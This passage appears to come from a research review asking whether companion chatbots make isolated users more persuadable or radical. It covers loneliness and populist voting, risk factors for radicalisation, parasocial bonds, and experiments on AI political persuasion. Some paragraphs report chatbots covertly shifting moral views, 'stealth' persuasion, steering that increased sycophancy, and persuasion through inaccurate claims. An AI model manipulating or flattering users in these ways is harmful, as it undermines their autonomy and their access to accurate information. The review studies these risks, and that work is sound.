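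These are snapshots, so they can't show that isolation changed anyone's vote. Langenkamp and Bienstman controlled for age, education, income, unemployment, left–right views and other factors, but not for health. People who are ill tend to go out less and may also find it harder to vote. When the researchers also controlled for attitudes to immigration, two of the four links with right-wing populism were no longer statistically significant. They suggest that weak social connection may lead to populist voting partly through these attitudes.

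Newer studies of populism have produced conflicting results. *Loneliness is positively associated with populist radical right support* (2025) reports that lonelier people in the Netherlands were more likely to support the populist radical right in all 15 tests between 2008 and 2023, and that 11 of these results were statistically significant. The odds ratios ranged from 1.1 to 1.38, so if 15 in 100 people supported such a party, the number would rise to between 16 and 20. Of the eight other countries, only Denmark showed a significant link, but the samples from these eight countries were too small to detect weak effects reliably.

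Bogatyreva, Albath and Greifeneder (2024), in *Ostracism as a threat to modern democracies*, found no link between feeling ostracised and voting for left-wing or right-wing populists in 11 European countries. The paper was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before seeing any results, which reduces the risk of reporting a chance finding.

The type of loneliness may explain some of the disagreement. Berlingieri, d'Hombres and Kovacic (2025), in *Disentangling loneliness and trust in populist voting behaviour in Europe*, studied more than 25,000 people in 27 EU countries. Social loneliness, which usually means missing a wider circle of friends, was associated with voting for populist parties, especially on the far right. Emotional loneliness, or missing someone close, was associated with voting for non-populist left-leaning parties. The researchers also measured trust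 using a game with money, and people who trusted less were more likely to support right-wing populists. Loneliness mattered more among women and older people, while trust mattered more among men and the middle-aged.

The findings on turnout are more consistent. Bogatyreva and colleagues found that people who felt ostracised were less likely to vote. Langenkamp, in *Lonely Hearts, Empty Booths?*, found that lonelier people in Germany and the Netherlands were less likely to intend to vote. Bae used British data on the same people over time and found that the persistently lonely were about 3 percentage points less likely to vote. They were also less satisfied with democracy and felt less of a duty to take part.

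But people who vote less may still be active in politics. In American surveys, Bae found that lonelier people voted less but protested, signed petitions and joined boycotts more. In *The Lonely Citizen Vs. The Isolated Citizen*, Marolla proposes that isolation leads people to withdraw from politics because nobody invites them to take part, while loneliness leads them to support radical parties. Marolla plans to test this by following the same Dutch people over time. This would help because most of the studies above measure loneliness or exclusion, and so provide little evidence about people who are isolated but don't feel lonely.

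### How the premise fares for each kind of influence

Isolation has not been shown to make people easier to persuade. Brief exclusion makes people more agreeable towards possible friends, but Bae's experiment found no extra openness to corrections, and long-term loneliness may make people harder to persuade. It would be reasonable to assume that isolated users are about as persuadable as anyone else until someone shows otherwise.

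There is a better case that isolation reinforces suspicions people already hold than that it makes them easier to persuade of new ones. With fewer people to correct them, isolated people would be more likely to keep an existing suspicion, and distrust and the search for someone to blame would lead them to favour it over reassuring explanations. The correlations between isolation and conspiracy belief fit this account, but research has not found a corresponding change within individuals, which is serious evidence against it. Radicalisation is too rare to study well through surveys of ordinary voters, so people who join extreme groups need to be studied separately.

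Weak social ties are most consistently linked with political withdrawal, but that link describes how isolated people already behave. If Derek stopped voting when he moved to the town, his two years of talking to Josie can't be the reason, though a chatbot could still make him less likely to start again.

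## Whether isolation leads people towards extremism

Even if isolation doesn't make people easier to persuade in general, it could push a few of them towards extremism. This would matter for companion chatbots because one violent user can do more harm than thousands whose views on an ordinary policy issue shift slightly.

### Attitudes, intentions and violence

Suppose Derek comes to believe that burning down the asylum hotel would be justified. Researchers call this a radical attitude. If he is willing to do it himself, he has a radical intention, and if he sets fire to the building, that is radical behaviour. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz et al., 2021), a systematic review of research in democratic countries, distinguishes the three because most people with radical attitudes never act on them. It cites an estimate that fewer than 1% ever commit violence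 for their beliefs.

Predictors also differ in strength across the three outcomes. Being male has a correlation of 0.10 with radical attitudes but 0.39 with radical violence (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For unemployment the figures are 0.05 and 0.19. A survey that links isolation to sympathy for violence therefore doesn't show that isolated people are more likely to attack anyone.

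### How isolation compares with other risk factors

Wolfowicz and colleagues combined results from 127 studies, covering about 100 possible factors for attitudes and fewer for intentions and violence. Loneliness isn't a separate factor in their review. The closest factor to social isolation is "disconnectedness", a lack of social contacts or activities. The table compares disconnectedness and some related factors with several of the strongest factors. The figures are correlations, and a dash means the review gives no estimate.

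| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnectedness | 0.16 | – | – |
| Feeling supported by others | −0.12 | – | – |
| Anomia (feeling alienated from society) | 0.19 | 0.25 | – |
| Low integration (weak attachment to society) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Deviant peers | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Moral neutralisation (excusing wrongdoing) | 0.32 | 0.36 | – |
| Dehumanising others | 0.43 | – | – |
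| Identity fusion (feeling at one with a group) | – | 0.52 | – |
| Previous imprisonment | – | – | 0.63 |

Disconnected people hold somewhat more radical attitudes on average. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation more disconnected than average would be expected to hold more radical attitudes than about 56% of people, compared with 50% for someone of average disconnectedness. This estimate comes from seven samples with about 2,200 people in total. The review gives no figure for the link between disconnectedness and violence. It does give one for low integration and violence, but integration means attachment to society, which someone with plenty of friends may lack.

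Some of the larger estimates are also uncertain. The figure for dehumanising others comes from two samples totalling 394 people, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.72.

Social contact can also be a risk factor. Online contact with extremists correlates with violence at 0.31, about the same as having deviant friends. Feeling closely connected to one's own group correlates with radical intentions at 0.23. So it matters who the contact is with, and having a chatbot that approved of one's violent ideas might be more like having a radical friend than having no friends.

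Most of these correlations, and 186 of the 206 samples overall, come from surveys taken at a single moment. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that the correlations don't show that changing a factor would change anyone's radicalism.

The factors also overlap. A man who feels that society discriminates against his group is likely to be angry as well, so each factor may get credit for the other's effect. Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, tried to separate them. They surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries and tested 12 factors in the same statistical models. Three kept a robust link with radical intentions once the models allowed for the others:

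- moral neutralisation, here meaning the justifications people give themselves for violence
- obsessive passion, a rigid commitment in which the cause controls the person
- perceived discrimination against one's group

Isolation wasn't among the 12 factors, so the survey can't show whether it has an effect of its own. The researchers chose the factors with the strongest correlations with radical intentions in the earlier review, all 0.33 or higher, and neither anomia nor low integration qualified. The other nine factors were identity fusion, commitment to a cause, anger, negative emotions, radical attitudes, past activism, willingness to engage in activism, a belief in the group's superiority and a sense that the group is worse off than others.

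Adding isolation to the models might not have settled this either. Suppose isolation matters because nobody is around to challenge a person's excuses for violence. A model that already accounts for those excuses would then show little or no effect of isolation, even though isolation had helped produce them.

The sample may also have missed many isolated people. It consisted of supporters of the governing party in most countries, and followers of the main religion in India and the Muslim-majority countries. People who have withdrawn from politics were probably less likely to qualify. Bélanger and colleagues also questioned 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. Moral neutralisation and obsessive passion still predicted radical intentions in this group, but the link with perceived discrimination was weaker and less certain.

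### Loneliness among Serbian teenagers

One study, *Contextual and Psychological Predictors of Militant Extremist Mindset in Youth* (Vukčević Marković, Nicović and Živanović, 2021), measured loneliness directly, using questionnaires given to 271 pupils aged 15 to 18 in two areas of Serbia. The "militant extremist mindset" has three parts: approval of violence, a belief that the world is vile, and a belief that a divine power justifies the struggle.

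Lonelier pupils tended to approve of violence more, with a correlation of 0.28. But loneliness had no significant link with the other two parts of the mindset, so the study gives little support to the idea that lonely people come to see the whole world as rotten. Approval of violence was more strongly correlated with believing that some groups should dominate others, at 0.45.

Vukčević Marković and colleagues also fitted a model in which bad experiences at home and at school lead to loneliness, which leads to approval of violence. The model fitted the data well, but the researchers had assumed the direction of cause in advance and questioned the pupils only once. As with conspiracy beliefs, some pupils may have lost friends because of their views. Average approval of violence was also low, at 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 72% of the pupils were girls, who approved of it less than boys did,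 so the results provide little evidence about the few teenagers who might become dangerous.

### Which comes first

*Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings* (Schuurman, Carthy and colleagues, 2023) compared 103 extremists who had planned, prepared or carried out terrorist violence with 103 who had not. Half of the 206 were jihadists and half were right-wing extremists. To examine timing, the researchers scored each person's social isolation on a five-point scale, once for the period before radicalisation began and once for the period after.

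Schuurman and colleagues found that the two groups were about equally isolated before radicalisation, with average scores of 2.4 for the violent group and 2.3 for the others. After radicalisation had begun, the violent group was more isolated, with an average of 2.6 compared with 2.0, a statistically significant difference.

According to a note under the table, higher scores mean less isolation, which would reverse the result. The note is probably a mistake, or the scores were printed the wrong way round. Other measures suggest that the violent group had fewer ties while radicalising. In that group, 45% were in a relationship, compared with 63% of the non-violent group, and 72% were in work or education, compared with 86%.

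If isolation before radicalisation explained who turns violent, the violent group should have been more isolated from the start. Isolation may instead result from radicalisation. If a man tells everyone at work about a supposed plot, some of them will start avoiding him, and he may decide that the rest are fools. The same person's isolation could then make violence more likely, since a man who has dropped his friends has none left to talk him out of it.

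*Regaining power*, a study of people who opposed COVID-19 restrictions, has the same problem. It links feelings of exclusion to radical intentions, but some participants may have felt excluded because friends had fallen out with them over their views.

If higher scores do mean more isolation, the violent group became only slightly more isolated (from 2.4 to 2.6), while the non-violent group became less isolated (from 2.3 to 2.0). The drop in the non-violent group's score therefore accounts for half of the later gap between them. Some non-violent extremists may have found company in the movement itself, and others through a partner or a job.

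Contact with people who disagree may matter more than company itself. Nearly everyone in both groups had encountered a range of views before radicalising. Among those who still had such contact during radicalisation, it decreased or stopped for 86% of the violent group and 50% of the other group. This is the closest evidence so far on what happens when people lack others to correct them, and it concerns a change in their contact with others. If Derek suddenly stopped ringing his sister because she argues with him about the hotel, that might be more of a warning sign than his two years of living alone.

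All 206 people were already extremists, so the study can't show whether isolation helped to make them so. That would require a comparison with people who weren't extremists. For 57% of the cases, the researchers had only secondary sources, such as court verdicts and news reports. Journalists may look harder for signs of isolation in someone who has planned an attack than in someone who has quietly left an extremist group.

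### Experiments with extreme groups

Experiments can show which came first, because researchers create the exclusion and then measure what follows. Hales and Williams (2018), in *Marginalized individuals and extremism*, used Cyberball, the rigged ball-tossing game. Excluded students were more open to attending a meeting of a campus group that campaigned for lower tuition fees by extreme but legal means, such as blockading the campus. In a second experiment, excluded participants were more open to joining a gang.

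Pfundmair reported similar results in 2019. Excluded participants were more supportive of extreme actions for a cause they believed in, including threats of violence. In another experiment, people who had been ignored on a video call were more willing to damage property for animal rights, apparently because exclusion made them feel less in control.

The effect seems to depend on how the group approaches people. In a master's thesis, *Ostracism and Interest in Extreme Groups*, Hales (2014) found that excluded participants were more willing to attend an extreme group's meeting after somebody had tried to recruit them. When Hales tried to repeat the finding without any personal contact, exclusion made no difference. This fits with the conformity experiments, in which excluded people mostly went along with those who might accept them, but one failed replication doesn't prove that contact is necessary.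 Nobody knows whether a chatbot would count as personal contact. It can make a user feel welcome, but it can only invite them to meetings that other people hold.

The effect also depends on the person. Renström, Bäck and Knapton (2020), in *Exploring a pathway to radicalization*, ran four experiments in which a radical group accepted people who had just been excluded. In all four, exclusion drew people who were sensitive to rejection towards the group. But only the smallest experiment, with 40 participants, found an effect on participants in general. The other three, with 104, 308 and 1,041, did not. So exclusion probably affects a minority of people, and a researcher who looked only at the average could miss the effect.

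All of these experiments measure what people say they think or would do shortly after a brief exclusion. Being willing to attend a meeting about tuition fees is very different from being willing to commit terrorism, and the evidence on exclusion that lasts for years is mixed. According to *Chronic Social Exclusion, Radicalization, and Extremism* (2024), theoretical models predict that people who are excluded for a long time will become resigned and withdraw. This would fit the evidence that people with weak social ties tend not to vote. In a survey for the thesis, however, Hales found that people who often felt ostracised were more interested in the Westboro Baptist Church, Mormonism, Scientology and Alcoholics Anonymous. Alcoholics Anonymous is not an extremist group by ordinary standards, so perhaps these people mainly wanted a group that would accept them.

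### Why screening lonely users would fail

Isolation could raise the risk of violence considerably and still be almost useless for predicting who will become violent. In an invented example, a country has 10 million adults, of whom 100 will commit political violence. Isolated people make up 20% of these adults, or 2 million, and each has three times the risk of an adult who is not isolated.

If the risk for everyone else is *r*, then:

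8,000,000 × *r* + 2,000,000 × 3*r* = 100

This gives an *r* of about 1 in 140,000. Isolated people have three times that risk, or about 1 in 47,000, so about 43 of the 100 violent people are isolated. After the attacks, newspapers could truthfully report that more than four in ten attackers were isolated, about twice the share of isolated people in the population. But a company that flagged every isolated adult would flag 2 million people to find those 43, and would miss the other 57.

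Even a much better test would mostly flag harmless people. If it identified 90 of the 100 future attackers and wrongly flagged only 1% of everybody else, it would flag about 100,000 harmless people, and only about 1 in every 1,100 people flagged would be a future attacker. No known test of loneliness comes near this accuracy.

Memorable cases can hide this problem. People remember the man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow after confiding in a chatbot, but they rarely hear about the isolated users who talk to one every night and never hurt anyone.

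Reducing isolation could still prevent attacks. If isolation caused all of the extra risk in the invented example, ending it would prevent about 29 of the 100 attacks, because the people who had been isolated would commit 14 instead of 43. Helping people find company doesn't require guessing who is dangerous, and it would be worth doing even if it prevented no attacks.

Screening could do harm. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that risk assessments often give every factor the same weight, which can produce many false alarms, and that badly chosen factors can stigmatise whole communities and so increase the risk of radicalisation. A user's statements about violence would be a better guide than loneliness, since radical attitudes correlate with radical violence at 0.30. But if fewer than 1% of people with such attitudes ever act on them, more than 99% of those flagged for their attitudes alone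 would never have attacked anyone. If Derek found out that the app had reported him for being lonely, he would have a real reason to think that people were watching him.

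## How attachment to a media figure or chatbot affects persuasion

The third premise is about Derek's bond with Josie, which is separate from his isolation. He would be just as isolated if he spent his evenings with a newspaper instead. If attachment makes a source more persuasive, a remark about the asylum hotel should change Derek's views more when it comes from Josie than when it comes from a chatbot he has never used. Most of the evidence concerns bonds with broadcasters and online creators. Experiments on attachment to chatbots are recent, and few measure political views.

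### Bonds with people on a screen

Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl gave the classic account of the bonds people form with media figures in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956). Radio and television hosts chatted to the audience as if it could reply, and people came to feel that they knew the host, although the host controlled everything that happened. One example was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme in which a woman spoke to each listener as though he were her boyfriend. Horton and Wohl thought most people enjoyed such bonds alongside ordinary company, but that for an isolated person they might replace it.

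Later research gives little support to the idea that isolated people form stronger bonds. Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020), in *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, combined 120 studies from four decades and found no significant link between parasocial relationships and social deficiencies such as loneliness. People seem to form these bonds as an extension of their social lives, so a sociable man may take to a radio host as easily as he takes to everyone else. This weakens the argument about Derek, which depends on isolated people becoming attached more readily than others.

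Tukachinsky and colleagues also found that people with stronger parasocial relationships were more likely to be persuaded, a correlation they describe as strong. But these relationships were also strongly correlated with feeling similar to the media figure. Viewers may like a presenter because they already agree with the presenter about immigration. A survey would then find that attached viewers share the presenter's opinions, even if the presenter had changed no one's mind.

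### How a bond could change someone's mind

The most obvious way attachment affects persuasion is through trust. Derek can't check most claims about the council himself, so he has to decide whom to believe, and he may give a friend the benefit of the doubt.

By contrast, a viewer who identifies with a character sees events from the character's side and may adopt the character's views. Derek could write Josie a backstory as a lorry driver's daughter from his home town, which might make her opinions feel like those of his own people.

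A bond may also reduce counter-arguing, in which people silently raise objections while someone tries to persuade them. This effect is a major part of Emily Moyer-Gusé's 2008 theory of entertainment persuasion. People enjoying a drama or a chat with a familiar host aren't on guard, so they may resist a political point less than they would in a party broadcast.

Finally, people may agree because they fear losing the bond. This hardly applies to television, since the host never finds out that a viewer disagrees. Users can tell a chatbot that they disagree, but, as with the need to belong, the fear would matter mainly if the chatbot's warmth depended on what they said.

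If attachment persuades by increasing trust, a companion that the user loves but considers ignorant should have little influence, but it might have a good deal if attachment persuades by reducing counter-arguing.

### Following creators before an election

Correlations can't show whether attachment to a media figure changes people's minds, but an experiment can at least show whether following one does. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 presidential election. They encouraged some participants to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. One group was assigned creators who mostly made political videos, and another was assigned creators who mostly covered subjects such as food or comedy and only occasionally raised a policy issue. A placebo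 group was assigned creators who avoided politics, a further group received texts and emails on similar policy themes, and a control group received nothing.

Recommendations alone had little effect on what people watched. The main results therefore come from participants who could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about their creators' non-political content. These participants watched roughly 60 videos over the five months.

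Around the election, the groups following progressive creators held views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than the placebo group's. Part of this gap came from the placebo group becoming more conservative, probably because its members were spending more time on social media when right-leaning posts were doing well.

The donation results are more convincing because the differences also appear in comparisons with the control group. In January, participants chose how to allocate $100 among non-profit organisations, knowing that the researchers would carry out 50 of the choices. In the control group, 61% supported at least one liberal cause. The share was 13 percentage points higher among people who followed the mostly apolitical creators and 8 points higher among those who followed the political ones. Neither group became more likely to vote or protest.

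About 20% of the videos (around 12) were political in the mostly apolitical group, compared with 77% (around 46) in the political group, yet the effects on policy views and donations were statistically indistinguishable. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the mostly apolitical creators persuaded through trust, while the political creators persuaded through the number of political videos.

The participants' ratings only partly fit this. They found the mostly apolitical creators more trustworthy, by a quarter to a third of a point on a five-point scale. But they felt no more connected to them, so if a quality of the relationship explains the difference, it is trust rather than closeness. It is also possible that the first dozen political videos produce most of the persuasive effect, whoever makes them.

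Within the groups, people who felt more connected to their creators and trusted them more also changed their views more. But they gave these ratings after months of watching, so they may have warmed to the creators because the creators had persuaded them. Chmel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with ratings predicted from what they knew about each person beforehand, and got similar but less precise results. People who bond easily with creators may still just be easier to persuade. Researchers would have to assign the bond itself at random to rule this out.

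Some of the effect did not require a bond. The texts and emails raised the share supporting a liberal cause by about 5 points, although they demanded less attention than the videos. *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2025) found no change in attitudes in a month-long experiment with college students, according to Chmel and colleagues. A month may be too short to form a bond with a stranger.

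### Whether a chatbot bond is parasocial

Horton and Wohl's description of parasocial relationships fits attachment to a chatbot badly, though researchers often call it parasocial. Derek's app replies to him, adapts to what he says and remembers the dog's name. He can also change Josie's personality or delete her, which gives him more control than a listener has.

Users seem unsure what kind of relationship they have with a chatbot. Manoli and colleagues interviewed heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, who were often deeply attached to their chatbots but denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities such as sentience. Most of the features that distinguish a companion chatbot from a radio host could either increase or reduce the chatbot's influence.

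| Feature | Why it might increase influence | Why it might reduce influence |
|---|---|---|
| It replies | It can answer the user's actual objection | The user can argue back or change the subject |
| It remembers | It can connect a claim to the user's own life | References to stored details can feel intrusive |
| It adapts | It comes to seem like the user, which encourages trust | It drifts towards the user's opinions and has nothing new to persuade them of |
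| The user designs it | The user can create someone they would listen to | The user knows where its opinions came from |
| It is always available | It can return to a subject many times | Its charm can wear off |
| It is a machine | The user fears no judgement and confides more | The user may feel less close to it and take its views less seriously |

There is some evidence on the last row. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller, 2026) reports that an AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. Derek knows that Josie is an app, so experiments that hide from participants that they are talking to an AI may overstate how close he feels.

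### Loving Josie and ignoring her opinions

Suppose Derek loves Josie but thinks her political opinions are worthless. He made her up, so he sees no reason why she would know anything about the council. When she says the hotel plan might work out, he laughs and asks what she thinks of Saturday's match.

The chatbot's memory and quick replies make it better company for the user but don't make it an authority, so his attachment doesn't persuade him through trust. Identification doesn't persuade him either, because he doesn't see the council from the chatbot's perspective. Nor does fear of losing the chatbot, since its replies stay cheerful when he laughs at it.

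Josie might still influence Derek through reduced counter-arguing, because he doesn't take her seriously enough to check what she says. If she mentions that the hotel has 200 rooms, he may remember the number and forget where he heard it. She could also strengthen his suspicion of the council by agreeing with him, although she could never talk him out of it. People like it when someone they love takes their side, even someone whose judgement they don't rate. He might also skip a residents' meeting to spend the evening with her.

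Affection without respect therefore seems to protect Derek from persuasion better than from reinforcement or withdrawal. So researchers studying attachment should ask people separately whether they are fond of a chatbot and whether they think it knows what it is talking about.

### Experiments that make a chatbot warmer

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang asked both questions in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and answered again.

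All the assistants used the same arguments. Some were warm, meaning they praised the participant's questions and used emojis. Others explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job or hobbies. Some did both, and some did neither.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth, or only the personal references, made the fall in confidence about 7 points smaller. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither feature had a significant effect on trust. In every version, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, so an unfamiliar chatbot changed many decisions without any bond. Participants had no existing opinions about the fictional city, though, which probably made them easier to persuade than Derek would be on asylum.

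The trust ratings fit the example of Derek and Josie quite well. People who thought the assistant competent lost more confidence in the experts, while people who trusted it emotionally lost less. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the decision. The two kinds of trust also shared about 60% of their variation, so the opposite results could be partly a statistical artefact.

The study tested friendly wording more than attachment. Participants had a single conversation with the assistant, and even the neutral version scored above the midpoint for warmth. The results are good evidence that emojis and compliments don't make a chatbot more persuasive, but weak evidence about how persuasive a character is to someone who has spent their evenings talking to it for two years.

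Other experiments suggest that how people rate a chatbot doesn't reliably predict its influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), changing an AI's personality in a charity task affected how trustworthy and competent it seemed, but not how much people donated. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with two chatbots, one of which was instructed to shift their judgements. That chatbot did shift them, and the effect was larger two weeks later, though participants found it no more likable than the other. Liking a chatbot therefore isn't necessary for it to persuade, but could still make it more persuasive.

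### A month with a relationship-seeking AI

Attachment takes time to form. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week study in which about 2,000 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers controlled the AI's manner with a steering vector, a pattern that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Adding it made the AI joke, describe feelings and show an interest in the user's life, while subtracting it made the AI formal and distant.

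The relationship-seeking versions created more attachment. On scales from 0 to 100, participants scored 6 points higher on sadness when the week's conversations ended and 10 points higher on feeling understood. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting, and the most intense version put some people off. Over the month, sadness at parting grew, while the feeling of being understood declined. Participants' loneliness and social connectedness did not detectably improve.

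People found the relationship-seeking AI more likable and engaging than the distant one, but no more helpful. As with Derek and Josie, people can grow attached to a chatbot without gaining more respect for what it knows.

Kirk and colleagues also tested political influence. They assigned half of the participants to discuss UK policies with an AI that argued for each proposal, and participants rated their support before and after. Other tasks tested whether the AI could change moral judgements or persuade people to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The paper covers attachment and well-being, and leaves the analysis of influence to a separate paper. Even a clear result would be hard to attribute to attachment alone, because steering the model towards relationships also made it much more sycophantic.

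Political conversation seems to be a poor way to build attachment. Participants who discussed personal matters relied on the AI about 9 points more than those who discussed policy, and were more comfortable confiding in it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, people in the persuasion group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A companion that often argued about politics might weaken the attachment that was supposed to make it persuasive.

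### Memory and familiarity

If being known creates the bond, a chatbot with a memory should create a stronger one. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 992 people who asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the AI received summaries of the earlier conversations, another a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

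Participants felt closer to the AI with each session, and the increase was about the same in all three groups. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory mostly had no detectable effect, although it made people see the AI as slightly more of a friend. Closeness seems to depend more on repeated contact than on how much information the chatbot has about the user.

After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to follow the AI's advice than the third group was. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group over the five days. In a separate task at the end, people in the memory group accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions for using a household object, but no more of its impossible ones. Akbulut and colleagues treat the result for plausible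 suggestions as exploratory, and accepting a new use for a household object is very different from changing one's mind about asylum.

After five days, people in the memory group and the non-personalised group were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. This side effect may matter more for isolated users. The study had no group without a chatbot, so something else about taking part could explain the change. If the chatbots caused it, it would be an early sign that they can displace the people who might correct a user.

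### From creators to companions

Nobody has yet shown that attachment to a chatbot makes its political arguments more persuasive. The case for it relies on two findings from different settings: following creators can shift political views, and a relationship-seeking chatbot can increase attachment. It also assumes that the bond caused part of the creators' effect, which rests on exploratory analyses, and that a bond with software works the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for people like Derek who don't think their companion knows much about politics. A creator who reads the news and has thousands of followers may seem better informed than a character he invented.

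Both the creator experiment and the month-long trial assigned people a stranger to get to know. Chmel and colleagues argue that their results may understate the influence of creators whom people choose for themselves, because those bonds are probably stronger. But people also tend to choose creators they already agree with, so there is less to persuade them of. Derek chose to talk to Josie and also chose her personality, so his bond with her is more likely to reinforce his views than to change them.

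The link between attachment and isolation is even weaker. Loneliness doesn't predict bonds with media figures, and Character.AI users with few confidants were only slightly more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. Attachment may increase a companion's influence on anyone who becomes attached, including people with plenty of friends.

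## How much conversations with AI change political views, and whose

The fourth premise is that conversations with companion chatbots include political content that pushes the user's views in some direction. Researchers can pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot and compare their views before and after, so they know much more about the effect of political conversations on people's views than about how often such conversations happen.

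### Conversations that researchers arrange

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and before a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelics. In the election experiments, an AI argued for one of the two leading candidates over three to five exchanges. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that likely Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points, and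 about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

The largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to an AI for about nine minutes, then rated it again. The AI moved views by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 among people who had disagreed at the start. Among some participants contacted a month later, around 40% of the effect remained.

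Conversation itself seemed to help. The same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word written message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. But the gap in the larger study was only about three points, which a smaller experiment could easily fail to detect.

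*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved people by 12.9 points, the debaters by 8.3 and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. In a later experiment, professional canvassers moved people by 6.9 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

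When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So if Derek had one long argument with a chatbot about asylum in January, he would probably be close to his old opinion by autumn, unless the subject came up again.

### Why facts persuade more than warmth

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that rely more on connecting with the listener did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which uses sympathetic listening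 and personal stories. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by limiting some models to messages about as long as the debaters' and making them wait about a minute and a half before replying. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI became less persuasive, doing no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much, and it seemed more human than the unrestricted models.

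Nobody is sure why a large number of claims is so effective. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders' did, which suggests that the main reason is not that long, fast replies leave people no time to think of objections.

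Inaccurate claims can also persuade. In the 2026 study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false. But telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive in the 2025 experiments. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both 2025 papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

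Unfamiliar chatbots changed people's views within minutes, and giving the AI information about the user added less than half a point on average. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. These findings count against the idea that chatbots persuade people only because people feel close to them. If that were so, an unfamiliar chatbot should have little influence, and warm or personal techniques should work best.

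These trials didn't include an ongoing relationship between user and chatbot, which could add to the persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues say their results may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust, and they cite evidence that texts from friends can be unusually effective. But a companion's usual conversation is poorly suited to persuasion through factual claims. Derek can talk to Josie about the dog for an hour without hearing a checkable claim about the council, though he might hear thirty factual claims if he asked her to explain asylum law.

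### Getting people to act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, an AI encouraged 14,779 UK adults to support one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave about 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

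The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. Correlations based on so few points are imprecise, so a moderate link could exist. How much people said they had learned strongly predicted attitude change in both experiments (0.87 and 0.85) but didn't predict signing.

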